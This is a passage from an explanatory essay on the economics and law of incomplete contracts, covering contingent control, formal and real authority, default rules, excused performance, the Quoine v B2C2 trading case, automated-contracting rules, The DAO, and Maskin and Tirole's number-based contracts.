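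The same warden also has little reason to look for good ideas. Hart and colleagues find that a private contractor has a stronger incentive than a government employee both to improve quality and to reduce cost, and that the incentive to reduce cost is typically too strong. The better arrangement depends on how much damage the cost cuts can do. They consider the case for private maximum-security prisons weak, and the case for private halfway houses stronger because violence is a smaller problem there. They favor private garbage collection and oppose private armies. Schools and hospitals fall in between, partly because dissatisfied families and patients, unlike prisoners, can go elsewhere.

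Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent, including a 2016 report by the US Department of Justice. The model predicts this, although differences between the prisoners could also explain part of it. Critics have also questioned the assumption in *The Proper Scope of Government* that a government can replace its own managers more easily than a contractor. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* argues instead that public managers have weak incentives because they lack control rights, and that they lack those rights because governments are, quite rationally, softer about public managers' budgets.

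### Control that shifts with circumstances

So far one party has held the residual rights permanently. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton published a model in which control passes from one party to the other depending on events. An entrepreneur with no money of his own needs an investor. The entrepreneur cares about both profits and private benefits he cannot transfer, such as the satisfaction of running the project. The investor cares only about the money.

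In *Financial Contracting* (2001), Hart considers whether to close a project or continue it. The entrepreneur owns 10% of the cash flow and would get private benefits worth $100 from continuing. Continuing would lose $200 in one case and $80 in another.

| Loss from continuing | Better for the two together | Entrepreneur's choice | Investor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Close | Continue, since closing saves him $20 and costs him $100 | Close, saving $180 |
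| $80 | Continue | Continue, since closing saves him $8 and costs him $100 | Close, saving $72 |

The entrepreneur and the investor each make the wrong decision in one of the two cases. They may be able to correct the entrepreneur's mistake by bargaining. When continuing would lose $200, the entrepreneur will agree to close for any payment above $80, and the investor would pay up to $180. The investor's mistake is harder to correct. When continuing would lose $80, the entrepreneur would have to pay her at least $72 to keep the project open. He would willingly pay this, but he has no money.

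If the entrepreneur is always in charge, the investor may never recover her investment. She can always buy a concession from him, which seems to favor leaving him in charge, but she has to pay for every one, and if she foresees the loss she won't fund the project. Aghion and Bolton therefore give her control in the events where maximising profit does the least damage to their combined payoff, and give him control in the others. The contract sets the dividing line so that she just breaks even on average.

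For this to work, a court must be able to verify the event that transfers control, but the parties do not have to specify what should be done afterwards. A contract can give the investor control when earnings fall below a certain level, and let her decide whether to close the firm, sell part of it or find a new chief executive. Ordinary debt works roughly like this, since lenders can seize assets or push a firm into bankruptcy if it fails to pay.

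Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that the first version of the model had no private benefits. Instead, the entrepreneur was more optimistic than the investor about risky projects and kept control where their opinions differed most. Colleagues almost unanimously advised the two economists to drop this, because a model with both incomplete contracts and differences of opinion was too unorthodox. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a three-page comment on the published article, shows that the article's main finding about contingent control holds only under an additional condition.

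Venture capital contracts contain many terms of this kind. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies, mostly between 1996 and early 1999. In one contract, the investors gain voting control if earnings before interest and taxes fall below an agreed amount. Across the sample, investors hold a majority of the votes in 53% of financings if the founders meet all their targets and stay with the company, and in 69% if they don't. Voting control can change in 18% of financings, and in 25% of first rounds.

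The terms also provide for investors to give up control. In 95% of financing rounds, the investors' shares automatically convert to common stock if the company goes public and the offering meets certain conditions. The investors then lose their special voting, board and liquidation rights. Typically, the offering price must be at least three times what they paid per share.

Kaplan and Stromberg already had a relationship with the venture capital firms they studied, which were probably better than average. This isn't a serious problem if the aim is to find out what sophisticated investors do. A bigger limitation is that voting control doesn't depend on performance in about four-fifths of the financings. Hart also notes that the model does not by itself explain why investors take over when a company does badly. A founder may be the wrong person to run a company that has become very successful,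 in which case the investor should take over then. Hart suggests that founders would not work hard for success if it led to their being replaced.

### Formal and real authority

A person may hold the right to decide and still have little influence over the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors, and the board has formal authority over the executives, but each may approve whatever the people below them propose because those people know more.

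In their model, a boss and a subordinate can choose one of several projects that look alike until somebody studies them. Some of the projects are bad enough that neither would pick one at random. The boss learns how good the projects are with probability *p*, and the subordinate does so with probability *q*. Both can raise their chances by working harder. A boss who has learned enough picks her own favorite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favorite, worth α*B* to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She accepts, because the alternative is to do nothing. Her expected payoff, before the cost of her own research, is

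*pB* + (1 − *p*)*q*α*B*.

The subordinate's research affects the outcome only when the boss is uninformed, so the more the boss investigates, the less the subordinate does. Suppose the boss's favorite project is worth 100 to her and the subordinate's favorite is worth 60 to her. Her chance of becoming informed is *p*, and his falls one for one as hers rises, so *q* = 1 − *p*. If she never investigates, he always finds his favorite and she gets 60. If she investigates enough to be informed a fifth of the time, she gets 20 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 60 = 58.4, which is less than she would get by doing no work. If she is informed half the time, she gets 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 60 = 65, which may or may not justify the extra effort.

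The boss might like to promise the subordinate that she will accept his recommendations, so that he has a reason to work on them. But he can predict that she will want to overrule him once she knows which project is best for her. The new owner of the coal mine had the same difficulty when he tried to promise the manager that he would not interfere. Giving the subordinate formal authority makes the boss's promise credible. The drawback for her is that he will then choose his own favorite even when she knows of a better project.

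Aghion and Tirole also describe circumstances in which real authority passes to subordinates while formal authority stays where it was. This happens when a boss has too many subordinates to look closely at what each proposes, when decisions are urgent, or when several superiors must agree before any of them can intervene. External members of a thesis jury who get involved only once the document is finished usually have to accept it, and someone given a few seconds to approve an AI agent's proposal would be in much the same position.

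Who holds formal authority can also affect what the boss hears. If her interests and the subordinate's are far apart, he may withhold information for fear that she will use it to overrule him, so she may learn more by letting him decide. If their interests are close, Aghion and Tirole find that he may communicate more when she is in charge.

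## What do courts do when an agreement is silent or an unexpected event upsets it?

Ownership fills some gaps in a contract without anyone going to court. For example, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to do a second print run. But ownership doesn't settle what the printer owes if the books arrive late, or whether he owes anything if the press burns down. If the contract doesn't cover lateness, a judge applies a default rule. After a fire, the judge may excuse one or both sides from performing.

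### Default rules

Suppose a farmer agrees to sell 1,000 bushels of wheat at $6 each and fails to deliver when the market price is $8. If the contract doesn't mention damages, the usual default is that the farmer owes the difference between the two prices, or $2,000. The law professors Schwartz and Scott point out in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* that a court needs only the two prices to apply this rule, so it can ignore almost all of the context. They argue that businesses will leave a default rule in place only if it works across many trades, and that the common law produced few such rules over several centuries. People who later drafted commercial codes didn't know enough about particular trades to write efficient rules for them, so they supplied standards instead, such as delivery within a "reasonable" time.

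The standard advice to lawmakers is to set as the default the term that most parties would have chosen. Suppose 80 pairs of traders out of 100 want term A, the other 20 want term B, and it costs $500 to write a clause replacing the default. If A is the default, 20 pairs write their own clause and spend a total of $10,000, compared with 80 pairs and $40,000 if the default is B.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that lawmakers should sometimes fill a gap with a term the parties would not want. This "penalty default" gives at least one party a reason to raise the subject and reveal what it knows. For example, an American court will supply a reasonable price if a sales contract omits the price, but will generally refuse to enforce the contract if it omits the quantity. Refusing enforcement in effect sets the quantity at zero, which hardly anyone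 wants, so the parties have a reason to write down a quantity themselves. They can do this much more easily than a court can work one out.

Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. The crankshaft of a flour mill in Gloucester broke, and the owners hired a carrier to take it to an engineer as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late, the mill stood idle, and the owners sued for their lost profits. The court ruled that they could not recover those profits. *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* (Bebchuk and Shavell, 1991) explains that courts throughout the common law world have since limited damages to losses that usually follow from such a breach, or that both parties can reasonably be assumed to have had in mind when they made the contract.

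To see how this could make a mill owner speak up, suppose a parcel has a 5% chance of arriving late with ordinary handling and a 1% chance with special handling, which costs the carrier an extra $20.

| | Ordinary sender | Mill owner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the parcel is late | $100 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss with ordinary handling | $5 | $500 |
| Expected loss with special handling, plus its cost | $21 | $120 |

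Only the mill owner's parcel is worth special handling. Suppose the carrier must pay for every loss in full. One customer in ten is a mill owner, but the carrier can't tell which. The average loss from a late parcel is $1,090, so the carrier gives every parcel special handling and charges everyone about $31 for the care and the liability. Ordinary senders overpay, and the mill owner pays too little, so he keeps quiet. Under the *Hadley* limit, a mill owner who keeps quiet pays $5 for the carrier's limited liability and bears an expected loss of $495 himself. Declaring the parcel's importance and buying full protection costs him $120, so he declares it.

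Ordinary senders could also identify themselves under full liability, by asking for a cheaper service. But then nine customers in ten would need a special clause instead of one in ten, so the *Hadley* limit may simply be the term that most customers want. Eric Posner, another law professor, went further in 2006 and denied that contract law contains any penalty defaults. The limit also doesn't always lead customers to disclose their needs, because a carrier with no competitors may raise the price of special handling to $400 once a mill owner reveals how badly he needs the shaft.

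A penalty default also requires one party to have the information already. The mill's owners, for example, knew that a delay would stop production. If neither party has thought of an event, neither can reveal anything about it, however harsh the default.

### Events that excuse performance

English courts once held people to an unqualified promise whatever happened afterwards. *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863) created an exception. Taylor had agreed to pay £100 a day to use a music hall for four days of concerts. It burned down six days before the first concert, through nobody's fault, and he sued for the money he had spent on preparations. The contract did not mention fire. The judges decided that both sides had contracted on the basis that the hall would still exist, so they read this into the contract as an implied condition. The fire therefore released both sides, and Taylor could not recover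 his costs.

Forty years later, judges extended the idea to a case in which both sides could still perform. In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had agreed to pay £75 for the use of rooms in Pall Mall on the two days of Edward VII's coronation processions. The king fell ill and the processions did not take place. Henry could still have used the rooms, and the written contract did not mention the coronation, but the court excused him from paying the £50 he still owed because both parties had understood that he was paying for the view. In the same year, the same court refused to excuse a man who had hired a steamboat to watch the king review the navy and to cruise round the fleet, because the fleet was still there to see after the review was cancelled.

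Almost every US state has enacted the sales provisions of the Uniform Commercial Code, which excuse a seller if an event makes performance impracticable and both sides made the contract on the basic assumption that it would not happen. Under the official comments, a higher cost alone is not enough, because a rise in the market price is the sort of risk that a fixed-price contract is meant to cover. But a severe shortage due to war, an embargo or a crop failure may excuse the seller if it makes supplies unobtainable or much more expensive.

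Judges then have to decide what counts as unforeseen. Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite report in *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies* that American courts have typically asked whether the parties did foresee the event, a less strict test than whether they could have. In one case, after a fire, the government cancelled a contract to cut timber on public land. The court allowed this because nothing in the contract or the parties' dealings suggested they had considered that the forest might lose its ability to regrow.

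However, a contract's silence about an event is weak evidence that the parties didn't think of it, since they also leave out events they consider unlikely. A Massachusetts court dealt with this in 1974 by asking whether the event was a real possibility that the parties could reasonably be thought to have foreseen. If it was, and the contract didn't address it, whoever had promised to perform bore the risk. Similarly, in *Lloyd v Murphy* (1944), a California court made a car dealer keep paying rent after the government restricted sales of new cars, partly because both sides knew war was coming when they signed the lease.

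Excusing performance ends the whole bargain, but the hardship rule in the *Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, published by the intergovernmental institute UNIDROIT, allows the bargain to be revised. The rule applies if an event fundamentally alters the balance of the contract by raising the cost of one party's performance or reducing the value of what that party receives. The event must have occurred, or become known to that party, after the contract was made. It must also have been beyond the party's control, outside the risks the party had accepted, and something the party could not reasonably have taken into account. An official comment in 1994 suggested that a change of 50% or more would probably be large enough, but later editions dropped the figure.

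The disadvantaged party may then ask to renegotiate, though it can't stop performing merely because it has asked. If the talks fail within a reasonable time, either side can go to court, and the judge may end the contract or adapt it to restore the balance. (The principles are not legislation. They apply mainly when parties or arbitrators adopt them.)

This changes the bargaining even if nobody goes to court. Suppose a supplier has promised parts at $100 each and the cost of making them jumps from $80 to $200. If the buyer can enforce the contract, the supplier loses $100 on every part and has no leverage. If both expect a judge to set the price at $150, neither will accept a much worse price when they renegotiate. But the judge must find out what the parts now cost and are worth to restore the balance, and the parties may have left those figures out of the contract because no court could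 verify them.

### Who could bear the risk more cheaply?

Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield proposed an economic test in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* (1977). If the party seeking to be excused could have prevented the event at reasonable cost, it should stay liable. If neither party could have done so, the loss should fall on whoever could have insured against it more cheaply. Which party that is depends on who could better estimate the chance of the event and the size of the loss, and on who could more easily buy insurance or spread the loss over many similar contracts.

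In one of their examples, a manufacturer builds a printing machine to a particular printer's design. Before delivery, a fire destroys the printer's premises and puts him out of business. The machine is useless to anyone else, and the manufacturer sues for the price. Posner and Rosenfield would make the printer pay, even though he did not cause the fire, because he knew more than the manufacturer about the risk of fire in his building and what a fire would do to his business.

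In 1956 the US government hired a ship from the Transatlantic Financing Corporation to carry wheat to Iran. Egypt closed the Suez Canal six days after the ship sailed, and the voyage round the Cape of Good Hope cost about $44,000 more, on a contract worth about $306,000. Transatlantic sued for the extra money and lost. Posner and Rosenfield's test gives the same result, because a shipping company knows the alternative routes and what they cost, and can spread the expense of an occasional long voyage over many short ones.

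The test is less helpful when each party has a different advantage. In *Taylor v Caldwell*, the owners of the hall knew more about the risk of fire, while Taylor knew more about what he would lose if the concerts didn't happen. The test is even harder to apply to events that neither party had conceived of, because neither could have estimated their probability. But one party may still be better able to absorb a loss, whatever its cause. For example, a company with a hundred ships can survive a bad voyage even if it never imagined what would go wrong.

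### A court that weighs insurance against investment

Anderlini and colleagues use a formal model to work out when a court should void a contract after an unforeseen event. They call an event "unforeseen" if the parties cannot describe it in advance, even though they can still forecast how likely and how costly it would be.

A buyer agrees to buy a widget at a fixed price from a seller who dislikes risk. Making the widget normally costs *c*, but with probability *q* an exceptional event raises the cost to *c* + *g*. The widget's value to the buyer also rises by *g*, so trading is always worthwhile, but a seller held to the old price bears the whole increase in cost. If the court voids the contract, the two negotiate a new price that covers the higher cost. The seller will therefore accept less favorable terms at the start if the seller expects the court to void the contract after an exceptional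 event.

The court can see roughly how large an increase was at stake, but not the actual costs. If it could verify them, the parties could write a contract whose price varied with costs and wouldn't need the court's protection.

Voiding contracts also has a drawback, because the court then causes the hold-up problem again. Before trading, the buyer can make a relationship-specific investment that raises the value of the widget. The buyer keeps the return only if the court enforces the contract. If the court voids it, the seller captures the return, because in the model the seller has all the bargaining power in the new negotiation.

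Suppose the buyer chooses a level of investment *e* between 0 and 1, which costs 50*e*² and adds 100*e* to the widget's value. Let *h* be the probability that the court enforces the contract. The buyer invests until the marginal cost, 100*e*, equals the marginal return it expects to keep, 100*h*, so it chooses *e* = *h*.

| Chance that the court enforces the contract | Investment chosen | Value added minus cost |
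|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 50 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 49.5 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 37.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

The damage to investment depends only on how often the court voids contracts, not on which ones. But the insurance is worth most when the possible cost increase is largest. So however many contracts the court voids, it should start with those that expose the seller to the greatest risk. Anderlini and colleagues prove that the best rule is to void a contract if the risk exceeds a certain threshold and enforce it otherwise.

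They also prove that the threshold lies strictly between the extremes. The table suggests that voiding a few contracts does little harm to investment and can spare the seller a ruinous loss. Voiding a contract because of a trivial risk would weaken the buyer's incentive to invest and give the seller almost no insurance.

By the time a case reaches court, the buyer has already invested and the event has happened. Voiding the contract just moves money from one party to the other. The benefits and harms of voiding it come from what future parties learn to expect, so the judge has to consider how broadly they will read the decision. If a judge excuses a shipping company because Suez closed, later parties may expect courts to excuse performance when Suez closes again, when any canal closes, or whenever transport becomes much more expensive. The broader the excuse they expect, the less they will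 invest in reliance on their contracts.

The parties can write a clause excusing performance after wars, natural disasters and "any other cause" beyond their control, but a judge still has to decide how serious a disruption must be to count. Half an inch of snow, for example, is beyond a trucking company's control and may slow its deliveries slightly, but it is too minor to excuse the company from its obligations.

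Anderlini and colleagues suspect that the court in *Krell v Henry* was concerned with fairness, because they see no significant investment in the case and no particular reason to think one party was more averse to risk than the other. They think the model better fits a 1986 case in which a dealer with an order for four bus chassis lost the sale because the company making the bodies had gone out of business. The dealer had probably spent money on the order, and sellers who expect courts to excuse buyers in this way will invest less.

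The threshold result also depends on one party disliking risk. If neither does, voiding contracts provides no valuable insurance and only discourages investment, so the court should enforce every contract. Large companies with many contracts may be nearly indifferent to risk.

### The case for enforcing what firms wrote

Schwartz and Scott (2003), in *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law*, argue that the law on contracts between firms should do nothing but help the parties maximise their joint gains. They limit the argument to businesses that should know how to write a contract: professional and limited partnerships, and corporations with at least five employees. It doesn't cover consumers, workers or, for example, a gift shop run by a retired teacher.

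They believe that such firms mostly want courts to enforce their agreements and give the words their ordinary meaning. If a document looks complete, the judge should treat it as complete and not search earlier drafts or conversations for further terms. Firms that want the judge to consider more evidence should be able to say so in the contract. Currently, judges choose the rules for interpreting a contract, and the parties cannot change those rules.

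Schwartz and Scott also think that the state can write few default rules that firms would want. A useful default has to be simple, apply in very few possible circumstances, work well for very different businesses, and not depend on facts that a court can't easily discover. A standard such as "reasonable time" gives a party discretion, so it is useful only if that party is likely to use it to benefit both. Firms contract out of bad defaults, so these defaults only add to firms' costs.

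LIBOR is an awkward case for close reading, because a judge who enforced the plain words of an old loan would have left both sides with the frozen rate. Schwartz and Scott could reply that the parties were free to renegotiate, which is reasonable for one loan but less so for an enormous number of contracts that all failed on the same day. Still, the replacement that Congress supplied comes close to meeting Schwartz and Scott's conditions, since it applies in a single event and a judge only has to look up a published rate.

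### When trading programs make the contract

A program that carries out an agreement follows its text more strictly than any judge. *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, concerned a dispute that began in April 2017. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, changed some passwords and forgot to update a program that used prices from other exchanges to place orders. Quoine accounted for about 98% of the trading that kept its market supplied with offers. The program stopped placing orders, and no warning appeared because someone had disabled the alert.

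Over six days the remaining offers ran low. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed the currency ether as no longer able to cover their loans. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available.

That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software normally based its offers on other people's. Maxime Boonen, who had written nearly all of the software, knew that the list of offers might one day be empty, which would stop the software, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

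Quoine's terms of use described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine asked the judges to imply a term allowing it to cancel trades made at abnormal prices because of a technical failure. The judges refused, because a court in Singapore can imply a term only if the parties left a gap, and this contract already had a clause on reversing trades. Like the LIBOR fallbacks, that clause gave a definite instruction for a situation its drafters probably had not considered. Quoine had also posted a notice on its website saying it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not told users that the notice changed their contract.

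The harder issue was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party behaved unconscionably and ought to have known of the mistake. But the programs had made these contracts around midnight, with nobody watching, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

Four of the five judges based their decision on what the programmer, Boonen, knew. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so B2C2's software did what Boonen had programmed it to do. The judges considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, so that a firm could not discover an error and leave its software running to profit from it. They asked whether he had known, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party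 would ever accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit this. They found that he had not. He had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep its software working, and to anticipate such a mistake he would have needed to foresee a "perfect storm" of failures.

The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances and not about the terms. The customers had chosen to trade through programs without reserving a right to review the results, and the judges refused to give them that right afterwards.

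Jonathan Mance dissented. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not submit unconditionally to whatever the computers do. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen's own reaction, at 6:15 the next morning, was to send Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought the majority's approach required a programmer to have foreseen either the particular error or that every trade at the fallback price would be an error. He would have allowed Quoine to cancel the trades, since B2C2 had recognised the error at once and nobody had suggested that reversing them would harm B2C2 or anyone else.

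The majority's rule lets traders rely on a completed trade, but it protects a programmer who has given little thought to what might go wrong. It is also hard to apply to nondeterministic software, such as an agent built on a language model. Nobody writes down in advance how such an agent will answer each offer, so a court can learn much less about any particular trade from the programmer's intentions. Mance's test doesn't depend on how the software works, though it leaves judges to decide how obvious an error has to be.

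### Rules for unexpected automated actions

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has since covered both kinds of software in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may choose to enact. The UN General Assembly's resolution on it, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), passed without a vote that December. Article 7 treats an automated system's action as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't disown an action merely because it was unexpected.

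Article 8, which is optional, softens this. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. The parties can agree to a different rule.

Article 8 would probably have made the customers' case easier in the Quoine dispute, because it doesn't require a mistake about a term or any intention to exploit one. The customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. But judges could disagree about the second condition, much as they did about mistake. B2C2 recognised the error as soon as someone checked the trades, which happened only after they had taken place. A judge might also read the "irreversible" clause as an agreement to a different rule. The negotiators considered a general provision on how to determine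 a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it, but left this to the courts.

American law also lets consumers undo some of an agent's mistakes. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood discuss a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They explain that, under a uniform law in force in 49 states, the customer can reverse the purchase if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and the company providing the agent can't remove this right by contract. They therefore advise companies to let customers review a purchase before it becomes final. They add that the practical effect of these rules is largely untested.

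Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the European Commission was considering whether to use the UN model or issue non-binding recommendations and contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could adopt themselves, though the European Law Institute had not approved them as of May 2026.

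### The DAO

In 2016 thousands of people invested in The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization), a fund that was supposed to need no court. It was a set of programs on Ethereum, a public ledger that many independently owned computers maintain. Investors used ether, Ethereum's currency, to buy tokens that would let them vote on which projects to finance. The sale raised about 12 million ether, then worth some $150 million, according to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. On its website, the fund told investors that its terms were those in the code and that no other document could add to or change them.

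The code let investors leave by moving their share into a new fund. It sent the money first and reduced the investor's balance afterwards. On June 17, an attacker used a program that responded to each payment by requesting another before the code updated the balance. This let someone entitled to 100 ether collect that amount repeatedly. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund.

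An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that the repeated withdrawals were a legitimate use of a feature in the code. If the code was the whole agreement, that argument is hard to dismiss. The programmers had never intended to allow such withdrawals, but the code had no gap there and ran as written. A judge could have considered what the investors had meant to agree to, but Ethereum had no judge, and nobody could be sure who the attacker was or which country's courts should hear the case.

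The code did allow some time to respond, because it held the stolen ether in the new fund for several weeks before the attacker could spend it. Ethereum's developers first proposed that the network's computers refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether, but they abandoned this plan when researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. They then wrote a new version of Ethereum's software that transferred the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim what they had paid. In an informal poll weighted by holdings, about 87% of the vote favored the transfer, though the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether.

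Most of the network adopted the new version on July 20. The old transactions stayed on record, but the new balances no longer followed from them, a change often loosely described as rewriting the ledger's history. In practice, the people who ran the computers had the power to decide matters the code had left out. Some of them rejected the change on principle and continued the old ledger, on which the attacker kept the money. That ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic.

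The rescue also left investors unsure what to expect next time, because the community had adopted no rule about which losses it would reverse. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a program that many Ethereum wallets depended on, freezing about 514,000 of other people's ether. The wallets' developers proposed another change to the ledger to release the money. This time, holders of most of the ether in the poll voted against it, and the funds stayed frozen.

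## If the parties can forecast their payoffs, do unforeseen contingencies matter?

The judges in the Quoine case and the people who ran Ethereum's computers had to deal with events for which nobody had written a suitable rule. Economists often explain such gaps by assuming that the parties could not foresee or describe everything that might happen. Maskin and Tirole argued in 1999 that this explanation is hard to reconcile with the models that rely on it.

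In Hart's example of the power plant and the coal mine, the plant's owner does not know that the troublesome impurity will be ash. But he works out how much of his future profit the mine's owner could capture if he built next to her mine, and compares this with the cost of building further away. To do that, he needs to know his possible gains and losses and their probabilities. Economists call this method dynamic programming. They start with the last decision, work out what each party would do and receive, and then move back to the decision before it.

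An owner who can do this calculation knows everything about the future dispute that affects his wealth, even though he can't name the impurity. Maskin and Tirole asked why he and the mine's owner couldn't write their contract in terms of the amounts of money and fill in the physical details later. Their irrelevance theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the two owners could do this and fare as well as if they had been able to describe every event in advance.

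Maskin and Tirole draw a rough analogy with a result that Kenneth Arrow published in 1953. People can prepare for every possible future by buying securities that pay money in particular states, then buying the goods they want once they see which state occurs. They do not have to order particular goods for each state in advance.

### A contract written in numbers

Suppose the two owners expect that some impurity may cause trouble, and that there will then be two ways of supplying the coal. Option 1 would be worth 100 to the plant and cost the mine 40. Option 2 would be worth 70 and cost 30. If the impurity turns out to be ash, option 1 will be low-ash coal and option 2 will be high-ash coal. If it is sulphur, option 1 will be low-sulphur coal and option 2 will be high-sulphur coal. The owners can't name the impurity or describe the two kinds of coal beforehand, but they know the four numbers.

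Maskin and Tirole call this kind of knowledge a number-based payoff function. They write it as *v*<sub>i</sub>(*k*, *y*<sub>i</sub>), meaning what party *i* gets from option number *k* if it also receives *y*<sub>i</sub> in money. An ordinary payoff function would have a physical action, such as "dig low-ash coal", in place of *k*. If the plant pays 60 for option 1, its payoff is 100 − 60 = 40 and the mine's is 60 − 40 = 20.

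The owners also need to know the probabilities of their payoffs. If ash will cause trouble with probability 20% and sulphur with probability 10%, and the payoffs are the same in both cases, the owners need to know only that those payoffs have a probability of 30%.

They can write a number-based contract, which assigns an option number and a payment to every set of payoffs they think possible. For the payoffs above, it might set a price of 60 and prescribe option 1, because option 1 yields a joint gain of 60 and option 2 yields only 40. For other payoffs, it might prescribe option 2 or no trade. When the impurity appears, somebody has to match the option numbers to physical actions. Maskin and Tirole call this match the "deciphering key". In the ash case, option 1 is low-ash coal and option 2 is high-ash coal.

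Either owner might lie at that point. The plant's owner could claim that option 1 was worth only 60 to him, or the mine's owner could claim that option 1 was the high-ash coal. Maskin and Tirole assume that a court can check whether a proposed action is physically possible but can't check the payoffs or the key. Nobody can audit what a load of coal is worth to a particular plant, but accountants can measure profits, so Microsoft and OpenAI mostly avoided this difficulty in 2023 when they defined AGI by the profits it could earn.

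The contract therefore has to include a mechanism whose rules don't refer to physical properties that the parties couldn't describe. "Do what the seller has proposed" is an acceptable rule, but "make the higher-quality good" is not.

### How a challenge exposes a lie

Maskin shows how such a game can work in his model, where a buyer and a seller know the good's value and cost but a court does not. The seller can spend money on research that makes the good more valuable to the buyer, and the buyer can spend money developing an input that makes the good cheaper to produce.

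Let the true value be 100 and the true cost 40, as with option 1. The buyer reports the value, the seller reports the cost, and the contract sets

price = reported value + reported cost − 80.

If both tell the truth, the price is 60, so the buyer gains 40 and the seller gains 20. (These figures leave out what each has already spent on research or on the input.)

The buyer would like to report a lower value. If he reports 60 and the seller doesn't challenge him, the price falls to 20, so he gains 80 and the seller loses 20. But the contract lets the seller challenge the report by claiming that the value is really 100. The buyer must then pay the seller a fine of 50 immediately, and the seller offers him the good at 80, halfway between the reported value and the claimed one. A buyer who valued the good at 60 would refuse, because accepting would cost him 20. This buyer values it at 100, so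 he gains 20 by accepting, and his acceptance shows that his report was false.

The midpoint price comes from Hart's version of the game, which tests a mine manager's report of her costs. Maskin lets the challenger choose any pair of offers, as long as an honest buyer would take one and this particular liar would take the other.

If the buyer refuses the offer, the challenge fails. There is no trade, and the seller must pay a fine of 100 to a third party.

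| What happens | Buyer | Seller | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports 100, no challenge | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Buyer reports 60, no challenge | 80 | −20 | 0 |
| Buyer reports 60, seller challenges, buyer accepts at 80 | −30 | 90 | 0 |
| Buyer reports 60, seller challenges, buyer refuses | −50 | −50 | 100 |
| Buyer reports 100, seller challenges, buyer refuses at 120 | −50 | −50 | 100 |

At the last step, a buyer who has lied and been challenged has already lost the 50. He ends up with −30 if he accepts the good and −50 if he refuses it, so he accepts. The seller can predict this, so she challenges the lie, because she gets 90 from challenging and −20 from not challenging. The buyer can predict the challenge, so he expects −30 from lying and 40 from being honest, and he reports 100.

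The seller has no reason to challenge an honest report. If she did, she would have to make an offer that a buyer with a value of 100 ought to refuse, such as the good at 120, and he would refuse it. She would collect 50, pay 100 and lose a sale worth 20 to her. So if both parties reason correctly, neither lies, challenges or pays a fine. Economists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each party's plan is the best available at every point in the game, including points the game never reaches.

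The fine for a failed challenge goes to a third party for a reason. If it went to the buyer, a lying buyer could refuse the good at 80 and collect 100, leaving him with 50 instead of −30. The seller would expect this and would let the lie pass. (Paying an outsider creates a different problem if the parties can renegotiate, because they would rather split the 100 between themselves.)

A similar test deters the seller from overstating her cost. Suppose her cost is 40 but she reports 70, which would set the price at 90. The buyer can challenge her, collect 50 from her, and ask her to supply the good at 55. She would refuse if her cost were 70, but because it is 40, she accepts and ends up with 55 − 40 − 50 = −35.

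The fines can be smaller than 50. Suppose the parties know that the value and the cost each lie between 0 and 100. A buyer who reported a value of zero would face a test price of 50 and end up with 50 minus the fine. Any fine above 10 makes this worse than the 40 he gets by reporting honestly, and a fine of that size also deters the seller from exaggerating her cost.

The price formula also solves the hold-up problem. Suppose the seller's research costs 6 and raises the value of the good from 90 to 100. The price rises from 50 to 60, so she keeps the whole increase of 10 and the research is worth doing. The buyer gains 40 either way. If the buyer's input reduces the seller's cost by 10, the price falls by 10 and the buyer keeps the saving. A fixed price would give the seller no reason to make the good more valuable to the buyer. The 80 in the formula only divides the gains, so replacing it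 with 70 would move 10 from the buyer to the seller without changing their incentives to invest.

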